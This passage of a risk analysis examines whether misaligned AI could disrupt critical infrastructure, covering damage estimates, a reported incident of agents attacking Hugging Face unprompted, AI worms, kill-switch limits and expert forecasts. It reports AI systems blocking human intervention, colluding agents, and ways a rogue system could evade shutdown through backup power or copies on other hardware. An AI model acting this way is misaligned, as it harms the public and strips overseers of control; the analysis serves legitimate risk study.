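As another check, GovAI's figures for a large blackout imply damage of about $143 per person per day without power. At that rate, $13.3 trillion in damage equals the entire United States losing power for nine months. The lower figure of $1.28 trillion equals about 26 days, which seems closer to a scenario in which hospitals and ports slow down and staff eventually take systems offline. The $13.3 trillion estimate is therefore best read as a sign that the damage could be enormous, and any figure within several trillion dollars of it would be about as defensible. Stix and colleagues also don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is, so the figure isn't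 an expected loss.

### When AI systems run the grid

In the other infrastructure scenario, utilities hand over much of their control of power grids to AI systems that turn out to pursue the wrong objective. The systems cause longer and more frequent blackouts to keep the grid in balance, and some of them block people from intervening. Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the US and the European Union goes unmet for three months. They multiply the unmet demand by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, an estimate of what customers lose in long outages.

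| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security AI locks people out | Two hurricanes, scaled to the whole US | $1.28 trillion | $13.3 trillion | $25.4 trillion |
| Grid AI causes blackouts | Unmet demand in the US and EU for three months | $0.82 trillion | $2.26 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The low figure for the grid is 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 per megawatt-hour, or $820 billion. Apollo's report gives it as $0.82 billion, which must be a slip, since the average is correct only with the larger number. This estimate is easier to trust than the one from hurricanes because it is based on the electricity customers would lose. But the price is rather high. It comes to more than $300 a day for the average American, over twice GovAI's figure.

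The most important assumption is that the blackouts last three months. If engineers regained control within a week, the same calculation would give an average of about $170 billion, still a disaster but less than a tenth of the original estimate. How long this took would depend largely on whether staff could still run the grid without AI, so practising manual control may be one of the cheapest ways to reduce the tail risk.

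### Who decides how much access AI gets

Both infrastructure scenarios require people to give AI systems a great deal of control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this has to happen. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to affect the world. They argue that institutions can limit that power even as capabilities grow. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and point out that engineers already have ways to control systems they don't fully trust, such as fail-safes and limiting each system to the access it needs.

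The power industry provides some evidence for this view. According to Wilden, uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities, which is how cautious institutions should behave. Amazon tightened its rules after an outage it considered trivial.

The main reply is that competition will make operators less cautious. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in more critical settings, with more permissions, because restrictions make it less useful. A utility that checks every AI recommendation by hand pays for both the AI and the checking. If a rival saves money by skipping the checks and nothing goes wrong for five years, the careful utility will struggle to justify its higher costs.

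Some of this pressure shows in how companies handle software failures. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane to have AI agents respond first when a system breaks and call a person only when they can't fix it. Tane has started a company around the idea, though he expects most teams won't adopt it. Hochstein compares the proposal to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built. To be useful in an emergency, such an agent would need permission to make major changes quickly, and that access would be dangerous if the agent had a harmful goal.

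Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think society would very likely face such a threat at some point, since ordinary malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved misalignment. But that could take a long time. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 69 years, and at 0.1% a year it takes nearly 700. Institutions that can't remove the risk could still make a very large difference by keeping the yearly figure low.

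The competition argument is probably strongest for businesses such as software companies, which can gain customers by moving faster. Many electricity and water utilities are local monopolies with regulators who care a great deal about reliability, so they have less to gain from being first. But they face pressure to cut costs and meet rising demand, and they buy equipment from competing companies.

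AI systems' access to infrastructure can grow without any institution deciding that it should, which is a problem for both sides of the argument. CISA notes that some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility with a strict AI policy could still install such a device as a routine replacement. The agencies advise operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and to insist on being able to switch AI features off.

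## The warning that AI agents could take over the internet, and whether they could be stopped

A utility that keeps AI away from its controllers still relies on the internet, and so do its suppliers, repair crews and customers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Amodei, 2026). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and Amodei thinks this one could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

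The word "persistent" refers to the fourth condition, that people fail to stop the system. If people could remove a botnet in a day, it would do far less harm.

### From one incident to the whole internet

Amodei starts with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had given them. Amodei thinks a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei also writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, agents that capable could arrive within a year. Amodei doesn't think the problem is limited to OpenAI, since other companies, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents.

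This argument assumes that misalignment stays about the same while capability grows. That may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI found that its usual protections could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer in the same test. The conclusion also requires that the swarm get enough computing power to operate on a huge scale and that defenders fail to remove it.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells such models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning about what AI could do also advertises how powerful it is, and an agreed slowdown might protect the leader's position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI that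 improves itself. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to look at what people outside Anthropic think of the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

### What security experts say

Several people in the security industry told Axios that the forecast was far-fetched. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies, so no single break-in would capture it all. Dhamani would rather ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, complains that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could happen.

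Others object that the July attack is poor evidence. Sabin notes that OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for that test. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test environment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the incident negligence.

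Misra's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. If training rewarded the agents for behaviour that led them to attack a company, similar training could lead more capable agents to do the same. The negligence also matters to the forecast, because a company that was careless once could be careless again.

The most concrete objection is that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the chips to run it, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run. Rob T. Lee of SANS told Sabin that this puts a "leash" on the swarm. The company behind a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while an open-weight model requires computers that somebody has to pay for. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the best current models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

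GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, breaking into a million similar networks would take roughly 15.4 million agent-hours and cost $168 million. Finishing within 30 days would take about 21,000 agents working day and night, compared with the 1,200 or so that used OpenAI's message board in July. A government could easily afford this, but a swarm acting on its own would have to take that much computing power without anyone noticing. Home computers would be easier to break into than these networks, and companies with good security teams would be harder.

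Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, doubts that developers would stay in control of their systems. He told Ortutay that a system might end up on hardware its developer doesn't control, and the developer would then have no way to switch it off. Thickstun said such fears would feel more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems.

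Some evidence of this kind already existed. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), University of Toronto researchers reported in June that they had built a prototype worm, a program that spreads by itself, which used AI to cross a test network without human help. Digital Watch's *Study warns of self-replicating AI malware using real-time reasoning* adds that the worm ran its AI on the infected machines, so it needed no cloud service and lacked the kind of leash Lee describes. But it took several days to spread through a small simulated network, and a model that can run on ordinary infected machines is probably much weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Thickstun's point about data centres still applies to the strongest models.

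A swarm could do great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. This claim is much smaller than Amodei's and easier to believe. Madduluri sells protection against such attacks, though several of the sceptics also work for security companies.

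### What past worms did, and what AI changes

An attacker with a good worm might not need 21,000 agents, because a worm needs no further attention once released. In the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study people misusing AI to make worms that destroy or scramble data. Most of their analysis of the damage would also apply if an AI system released a worm for its own reasons, but their estimates of how many attackers would want to release one would not.

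Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever. Both could have been much worse.

| Worm | Estimated damage | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | About $1 billion | An accidental "kill switch" in its code, which halted it after seven hours |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | Its makers meant to confine the damage to Ukraine, though it spread far beyond |
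| A worst-case version of either | Around $100 billion | Neither of these limits |

Amodei's "hundreds of billions" is therefore at least 20 times what NotPetya cost and at least double the worst case. To cause that much damage, a swarm would probably have to keep finding new ways in as defenders closed the old ones, which a traditional worm can't do. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* explains that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while the Toronto prototype can learn and isn't limited to a single weakness.

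Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to making a destructive worm is finding what they call an "elite exploit". Such an exploit takes advantage of a flaw in widely used software, gives the intruder extensive control of a computer, and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both attacks followed within three months.

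The leak was a kind of natural experiment because it gave other attackers the elite exploits they had lacked, and they used them almost immediately. Many people also seem willing to release a worm. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If AI could find elite exploits, individuals might be able to release such worms again.

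Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records about a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone could download the model, and it had no safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a world where AI stopped improving. The median estimate of the total expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

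Halstead and Righetti's own risk model gives a smaller figure, an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, partly because it counts only the first major attack. These are all expected losses, so they can't be compared directly with Amodei's figure, which is the damage if the event happens.

The survey was small, with 17 to 21 people in each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat its results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level of skill in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. These answers are out of date because they came before Claude Mythos, which was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti do not think anyone had met their condition when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of that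 quality would meet it. If AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is right, an open-weight model as skilled at hacking as the April version of Mythos would have been due between August and November 2026.

That makes a worm that causes very expensive damage look more likely than the survey respondents thought. It is weaker evidence that a swarm of AI agents would release one for its own reasons, because the estimates depend on how many people would want to release one.

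### Infected computers and power equipment

A worm could infect a million office computers without gaining control of any circuit breakers. Worms spread quickly among office computers because so many run the same software, but operational technology (OT) is much less uniform. A worm might still wipe the computers that run a control room's screens if they use an ordinary operating system, but the machinery could keep running, as the turbines did at the Polish wind farms.

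People can lose a service even when the equipment that provides it is undamaged. Ortutay gives the example of a cybersecurity company's faulty update in 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world. The update damaged no aircraft or hospital equipment, but staff couldn't use the computers they needed to do their jobs. This supports Madduluri's point about software providers, since one company's mistake caused all of these disruptions.

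Botnets can also interrupt services by flooding a network with traffic. Krebs on Security's *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS* (2025) describes a botnet, made up mostly of hijacked household devices, that briefly sent nearly 30 trillion bits of data per second. So many of the devices were on American internet providers' networks that the collateral damage became hard to limit. These devices cannot run an advanced AI model, but an AI system could direct them from elsewhere.

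Communications are critical infrastructure, so an attack that cut off a country's internet would count as a disruption of critical infrastructure even if the power grid kept working. In TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, Craig Labovitz of Nokia says that people used to worry about websites, but "now the concern is countries". The same article describes how the authorities dismantled one botnet without repairing the hijacked machines, inadvertently leaving tens of thousands of them open to takeover by rival attackers.

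The most dangerous combination might be an internet failure during a blackout. Engineers restart a grid in stages and have to coordinate throughout, so losing communications could turn a blackout of hours into one of days. Neither failure would require a very sophisticated attack, but the two would have to coincide. Without a blackout, most of the damage from a worm would be lost data and working time, which could be extremely expensive but would kill far fewer people than a long power cut.

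### Can people pull the plug?

The common reply is that people can switch a dangerous AI system off. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them."

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines whether US authorities could stop a rogue AI by cutting the electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly enough. The paper covers only systems that have escaped human control. Misuse and ordinary failures are different because the system has an owner who can be ordered to act.

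Cutting the power is the last and least precise of six possible responses:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the system | Nobody is watching carefully enough |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | The system has access that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
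| Shut down the building's computers | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet and data centre companies | Many companies have to act, under untested or unsuitable laws |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the system is running abroad |

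Cutting the power would be most useful in a medium-sized emergency, where a moderately dangerous system is running on computers that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting money from them. The licence gave the model's developer no control over the adapted version, so the developer can't shut it down.

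In a much larger emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If a system could move to other computers faster than people could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably be useless. Legal delay therefore matters most when the emergency is too small for officials to ignore the law and the system is slow enough to catch. Such incidents could easily include a regional blackout.

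Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of finding the system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where the system could be running are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the giant data centres where developers train models.

Another is backup power. Data centres have generators so that they can keep working when the grid fails, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent examples. After a fire at a substation in Virginia in the summer of 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days (Gottlieb, *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*). During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could have more of the grid's power (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators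 during heatwave*).

Some new data centres may barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 12 projects that plan to get most of their electricity from their own power plants, with a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. These plants aren't always reliable. At one small off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines were offline for 24 hours in July, but the data centre kept running on diesel generators.

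The authorities would need to cut a data centre's grid connection only if its operator refused to turn off the computers. An operator that refused could keep them running on generators, so the power cut might not stop them until the fuel ran out or officials entered the building. Cutting off many large data centres at once would also leave the grid with more generation than demand, so grid operators might have to do it in stages.

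The remaining obstacles are legal and institutional. Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and that a power cut is "at best a weak backstop". They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

Lawmakers have not settled whether governments should have the power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, members of both US parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that such plans leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order,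 what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A kill switch in one country would also not stop a system running in another.

### Who would coordinate the response

Before anyone can shut down an AI system, they have to know that an AI system is responsible. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber of the Washington think tank CSIS, begins with an imagined attack in 2030. Power, phones, banks and traffic lights fail together, and the government suspects an attack but doesn't know who is behind it or why. Officials wouldn't know which data centre, if any, to disconnect.

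The cybersecurity agency CISA would coordinate the US response to an emergency of this kind, but Faulhaber points out that it lacks clear authority to direct other parts of the government. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and only a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers oblige them to cooperate. Faulhaber thinks coordination between agencies has needed improvement even in smaller cyberattacks.

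Faulhaber recommends a physical operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces and local governments would work in the same room, because an attack might disrupt the digital communications they normally use. He also wants infrastructure companies and the government to rehearse together for the most likely and most dangerous attacks. He is mainly worried about human attackers, but most of these measures would be just as useful against an AI system.

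Better coordination would shorten the time between discovering an attack and stopping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs 30 days to prepare a blackout, that defenders have a 5% chance of discovering it each day, and that shutting it down takes another 10 days. Defenders would have to discover the agent in the first 20 days, so its chance of success would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If officials could shut it down in one day, that chance would fall to 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. If defenders were instead twice as likely to discover the agent each day, and the shutdown still took 10 days, the chance would fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

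In this example, better monitoring at utilities would help more than a faster legal process, but neither would help once a cascading failure had begun. Switching off the AI system wouldn't stop a worm it had already released, since WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without AI.

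## What experts estimate and why the numbers differ

A 5% daily chance of discovering an agent is an invented number, like many of the probabilities in this debate. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the chance that an AI system pursuing a harmful goal will disrupt critical infrastructure. Several groups have estimated the chances of related events, and their estimates range from 0.5% to 80%.

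### The nearest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

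The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which makes this the most relevant of the surveys. However, such errors are malfunctions and most cyberattacks are misuse, and the results don't show how much of the experts' 62% comes from AI systems with harmful goals.

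In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about harmful goals, but not specifically about infrastructure. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over the next five years, including the risk that AI systems would pursue goals that conflict with people's. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this risk at about 17% without new precautions, and at 9% if companies and governments took practical precautions.

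"Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, at least $100 billion of damage, several countries without power or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, which published the scale, told the experts to go by whichever kind of harm was most severe, so we can't tell how much of the 17% reflects the risk of blackouts. A blackout across several cities would have counted only as "severe", one level lower, unless it also caused at least $100 billion of damage.

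*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked 111 people with national security experience, most of them current or former US officials, how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer to this much broader question was 33%.

Forecasting websites have narrower questions, with rules for deciding the outcome. In Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), 82 forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) was about governments using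 AI as a weapon. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* also includes a question about a Russian cyberattack that need not involve AI.

| Who and when | Event | Time span | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | To the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Panel survey (medians) |
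| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI systems whose goals conflict with people's | 2025–2030 | About 17%, or 9% with precautions | Delphi study (averages) |
| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 2025–2030 | 21%, or 12% with precautions | Delphi study (averages) |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% | Survey (median) |
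| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | Crowd forecast |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | Crowd forecast |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Cyberattack on AI systems causes a significant US blackout | Before 2028 | 11% | Crowd forecast |
| Metaculus, 2023–2024 | AI cyberattack gets the blame for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country | Before 2025 | 0.5% (did not happen) | Crowd forecast |
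| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025–June 2026 | State attack using AI disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country | Before July 2026 | 4% at the close (did not happen) | Crowd forecast |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Russian cyberattack on energy or transport in a NATO country causes physical damage or casualties | October 2025 to April 2027 | 6% | Crowd forecast |

### Different deadlines and different events

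Some of these estimates are closer than they look, because a disaster is more likely to happen over 25 years than over five. If the risk were the same every year, a probability p over n years would correspond to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). The panel experts' 62% by 2050, the Delphi study's 17% over five years, and the security practitioners' 33% over ten years would then all be between 3.7% and 3.9% a year. The close match is partly luck, since the three groups judged different events and the risk is unlikely to stay constant. Even so, the 62% should not be read as nearly four times as pessimistic as the 17%, because it covers a much longer period.

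Different deadlines can't explain all of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, which works out to roughly 16% overall (0.62 × 0.25). For about the same period, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of an AI malfunction that kills at least 1,000 people or costs $200 billion. Any such malfunction would presumably also meet the Institute's lower threshold of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The larger disaster can't be more likely than the smaller one, so at least one of the two groups must be far off.

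Small details in how a question defines a disaster can greatly affect what counts as one. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compares forecasts from two websites, and one reader asked whether the arrival of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek should count as a disaster caused by AI, because it had an impact of around $1 trillion on the technology sector. The author thought the question writers had more direct harm in mind, but that two of the questions did not explicitly exclude the DeepSeek case.

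The December 2025 cyberattack in Poland raises a similar problem. Three weeks earlier, RAND's forecasters had given a 6% chance of a Russian cyberattack physically damaging energy or transport infrastructure in a NATO country. The attackers wrecked controllers at wind and solar farms, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as physical damage.

The phrase "outside human control" is even vaguer. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only one in four gave at least a 10% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050. Most of them must therefore have expected people to regain control or had something milder than catastrophe in mind, and some might have counted a coding agent that ignores an instruction.

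Even the organisers of a survey can misdescribe its results. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, not the probability of rapid progress. The institute then corrected its report.

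### Seven views of a major attack

People with long experience of cyberattacks often describe scenarios instead of giving percentages. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a February newsletter, seven former officials and security experts described what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was the most certain, calling an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured" and saying it might be one year away, or five. He named Russia as a possible culprit, so his prediction concerns misuse of AI.

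Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects the attack to hit a few specific targets or a single industry, because he thinks it would make no sense for attackers to use up their best tools on everything at once. One possibility is an attack on a utility that cuts power to a major city or several cities in the Midwest. His reasoning applies to attackers who plan to act again later, but an AI system that expects its developer to shut it down soon has little reason to save its tools.

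Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, thinks AI is "scaling existing weaknesses", such as insecure software and automation that people trust too much. She expects attackers to manipulate the data fed to an autonomous system so that it does harm while working as designed. A utility's own AI system could then cause an outage without having a harmful goal.

Only Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, described something close to the infrastructure claim. In his scenario, attackers lose control of their AI agents and "suddenly there is an attack on our critical infrastructure", probably against a poorly protected service such as water or food. The newsletter quotes him as describing a non-state group that doesn't have the best model. Axios' *The Big One*, based on the same interviews, instead describes a state that has already broken into such systems and accidentally causes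 an outage.

The two versions would lead to different estimates because the state's agents already have access, which meets the condition of opportunity, while the smaller group's agents would still have to break in. In both versions, people start the operation. It is unclear whether the agents then pursue a harmful goal of their own or just do more damage than anyone planned, without having such a goal.

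The other three have different worries. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, fears that AI could disable backup systems along with the main ones, which would make a blackout last longer. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, is most concerned about hospitals. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries that AI will make leaders too confident about launching an attack. Axios found that the group generally thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

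### Disagreement over the four conditions

The Delphi experts' written explanations of their answers show that they disagree widely about whether AI systems will have harmful goals. One argued that harm comes from the human values in a model and not from any goals of its own. Another thought that, without new precautions, dangerous misalignment was likely to arise and go unnoticed at first. A third expected many narrow systems, including ones that manage power grids, to cause smaller-scale damage by optimising for the wrong thing. The third view comes closest to describing an AI-caused blackout, but someone who holds it might give a low probability to the catastrophe the survey asked about.

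*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by someone with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, gives no number but makes the most careful case for a low one. It argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or go too far to finish it, but don't pretend to do the task while working towards an unrelated goal. If so, one AI model can monitor another, because the two won't conspire. The essay accepts that this could change as models become more capable, and that even bounded misalignment could do great harm where the stakes are high.

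The July attack on Hugging Face partly fits this description, since the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given. But hundreds of agents with separate tasks worked together on it, which is a reason to be less confident that a monitor would never join in.

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. According to the essay, defenders will probably benefit more in the end, because even a small organisation could afford AI agents that install updates and watch for intruders around the clock. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 57% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. Both could be right, since attackers may adopt AI sooner, as the essay acknowledges. Utilities may be the last to benefit because they replace and update their OT slowly. A forecaster estimating the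 risk up to 2028 could therefore reasonably give a higher yearly figure than one estimating it up to 2050.

Estimates of opportunity depend on which operator people imagine. One of the security practitioners thought the targets at highest risk were water, rural power and municipal systems with few resources, not large, well-funded companies. Someone who pictures a small town's waterworks will probably give a higher estimate than someone who pictures a national grid operator.

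The same 42 people were also asked whether operators could regain control of an AI that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The other 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had built the system. That answer is sensible, but it means a forecaster has to predict how carefully thousands of companies will behave. The Delphi experts faced the same difficulty, and their estimate for harmful goals nearly halves if companies and governments take practical precautions.

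### Who answers the surveys

People often suspect that these surveys mostly reach those who already worry about AI, and that is a fair criticism of the Delphi study. Nearly all of its participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and they estimated only the risks in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts.

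The Delphi experts may also have found it hard to give small probabilities. Even with precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, including toxic content and unequal performance across groups, so they may not have been able to tell a 5% risk from a 0.5% one. If the risks were independent, these estimates would imply at least a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of one or more catastrophes by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way because they are probably correlated.

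Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, supported the survey. The answers also varied so widely that few were close to the median. A quarter of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 15% or less, and another quarter put it at 75% or more.

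The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is harder to dismiss as alarmist because its superforecasters gave a higher probability than its AI experts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme disasters much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But an accident that kills 50 people is far more ordinary than the end of civilisation, and people who doubt that civilisation will end may still expect such an accident.

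The surveys aren't fully independent either. Tkeshelashvili is also a contributing author of the Delphi study, and two Forecasting Research Institute staff members helped write the national security survey.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two of the forecasts in the table have reached their deadlines. Neither event happened, as the forecasters expected, but this is weak evidence that they are good at predicting such events. If each event had had a 20% chance, the chance of neither happening would still have been 64%. RAND's 4% is also the last figure before the question closed, when the forecasters already knew what had happened in nearly all of the period.

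An attack can easily happen just after a forecast's deadline. Weeks after RAND's question closed, the British press reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days. The reported outage was longer than the two hours RAND required, but the attack would have counted only if the hackers had made substantial use of AI.

Forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too cautious than too bold. AISI and the experts GovAI consulted about computer worms both estimated how fast AI's hacking skill would grow, and both sets of estimates soon looked too slow. Estimates of harm aren't necessarily too low by a similar amount, because more capable AI also helps defenders, and a capable system still needs a harmful goal and access to equipment.

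None of the estimates in the table accounts for the July attack on Hugging Face. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili notes that the survey closed on 15 July, before that incident became known. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes a member of the project who is sure that the recent incidents would have influenced the results. The incidents would probably have raised estimates of how often AI agents attack without instructions. It is less clear that they should raise estimates of blackouts, because they did not involve a utility.

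### What estimates of extinction can add

The best-known numbers about AI risk concern human extinction or a permanent loss of power. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for such an outcome was 5%, with no deadline. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are far less pessimistic. Even if AI advances rapidly, their median estimate is a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050.

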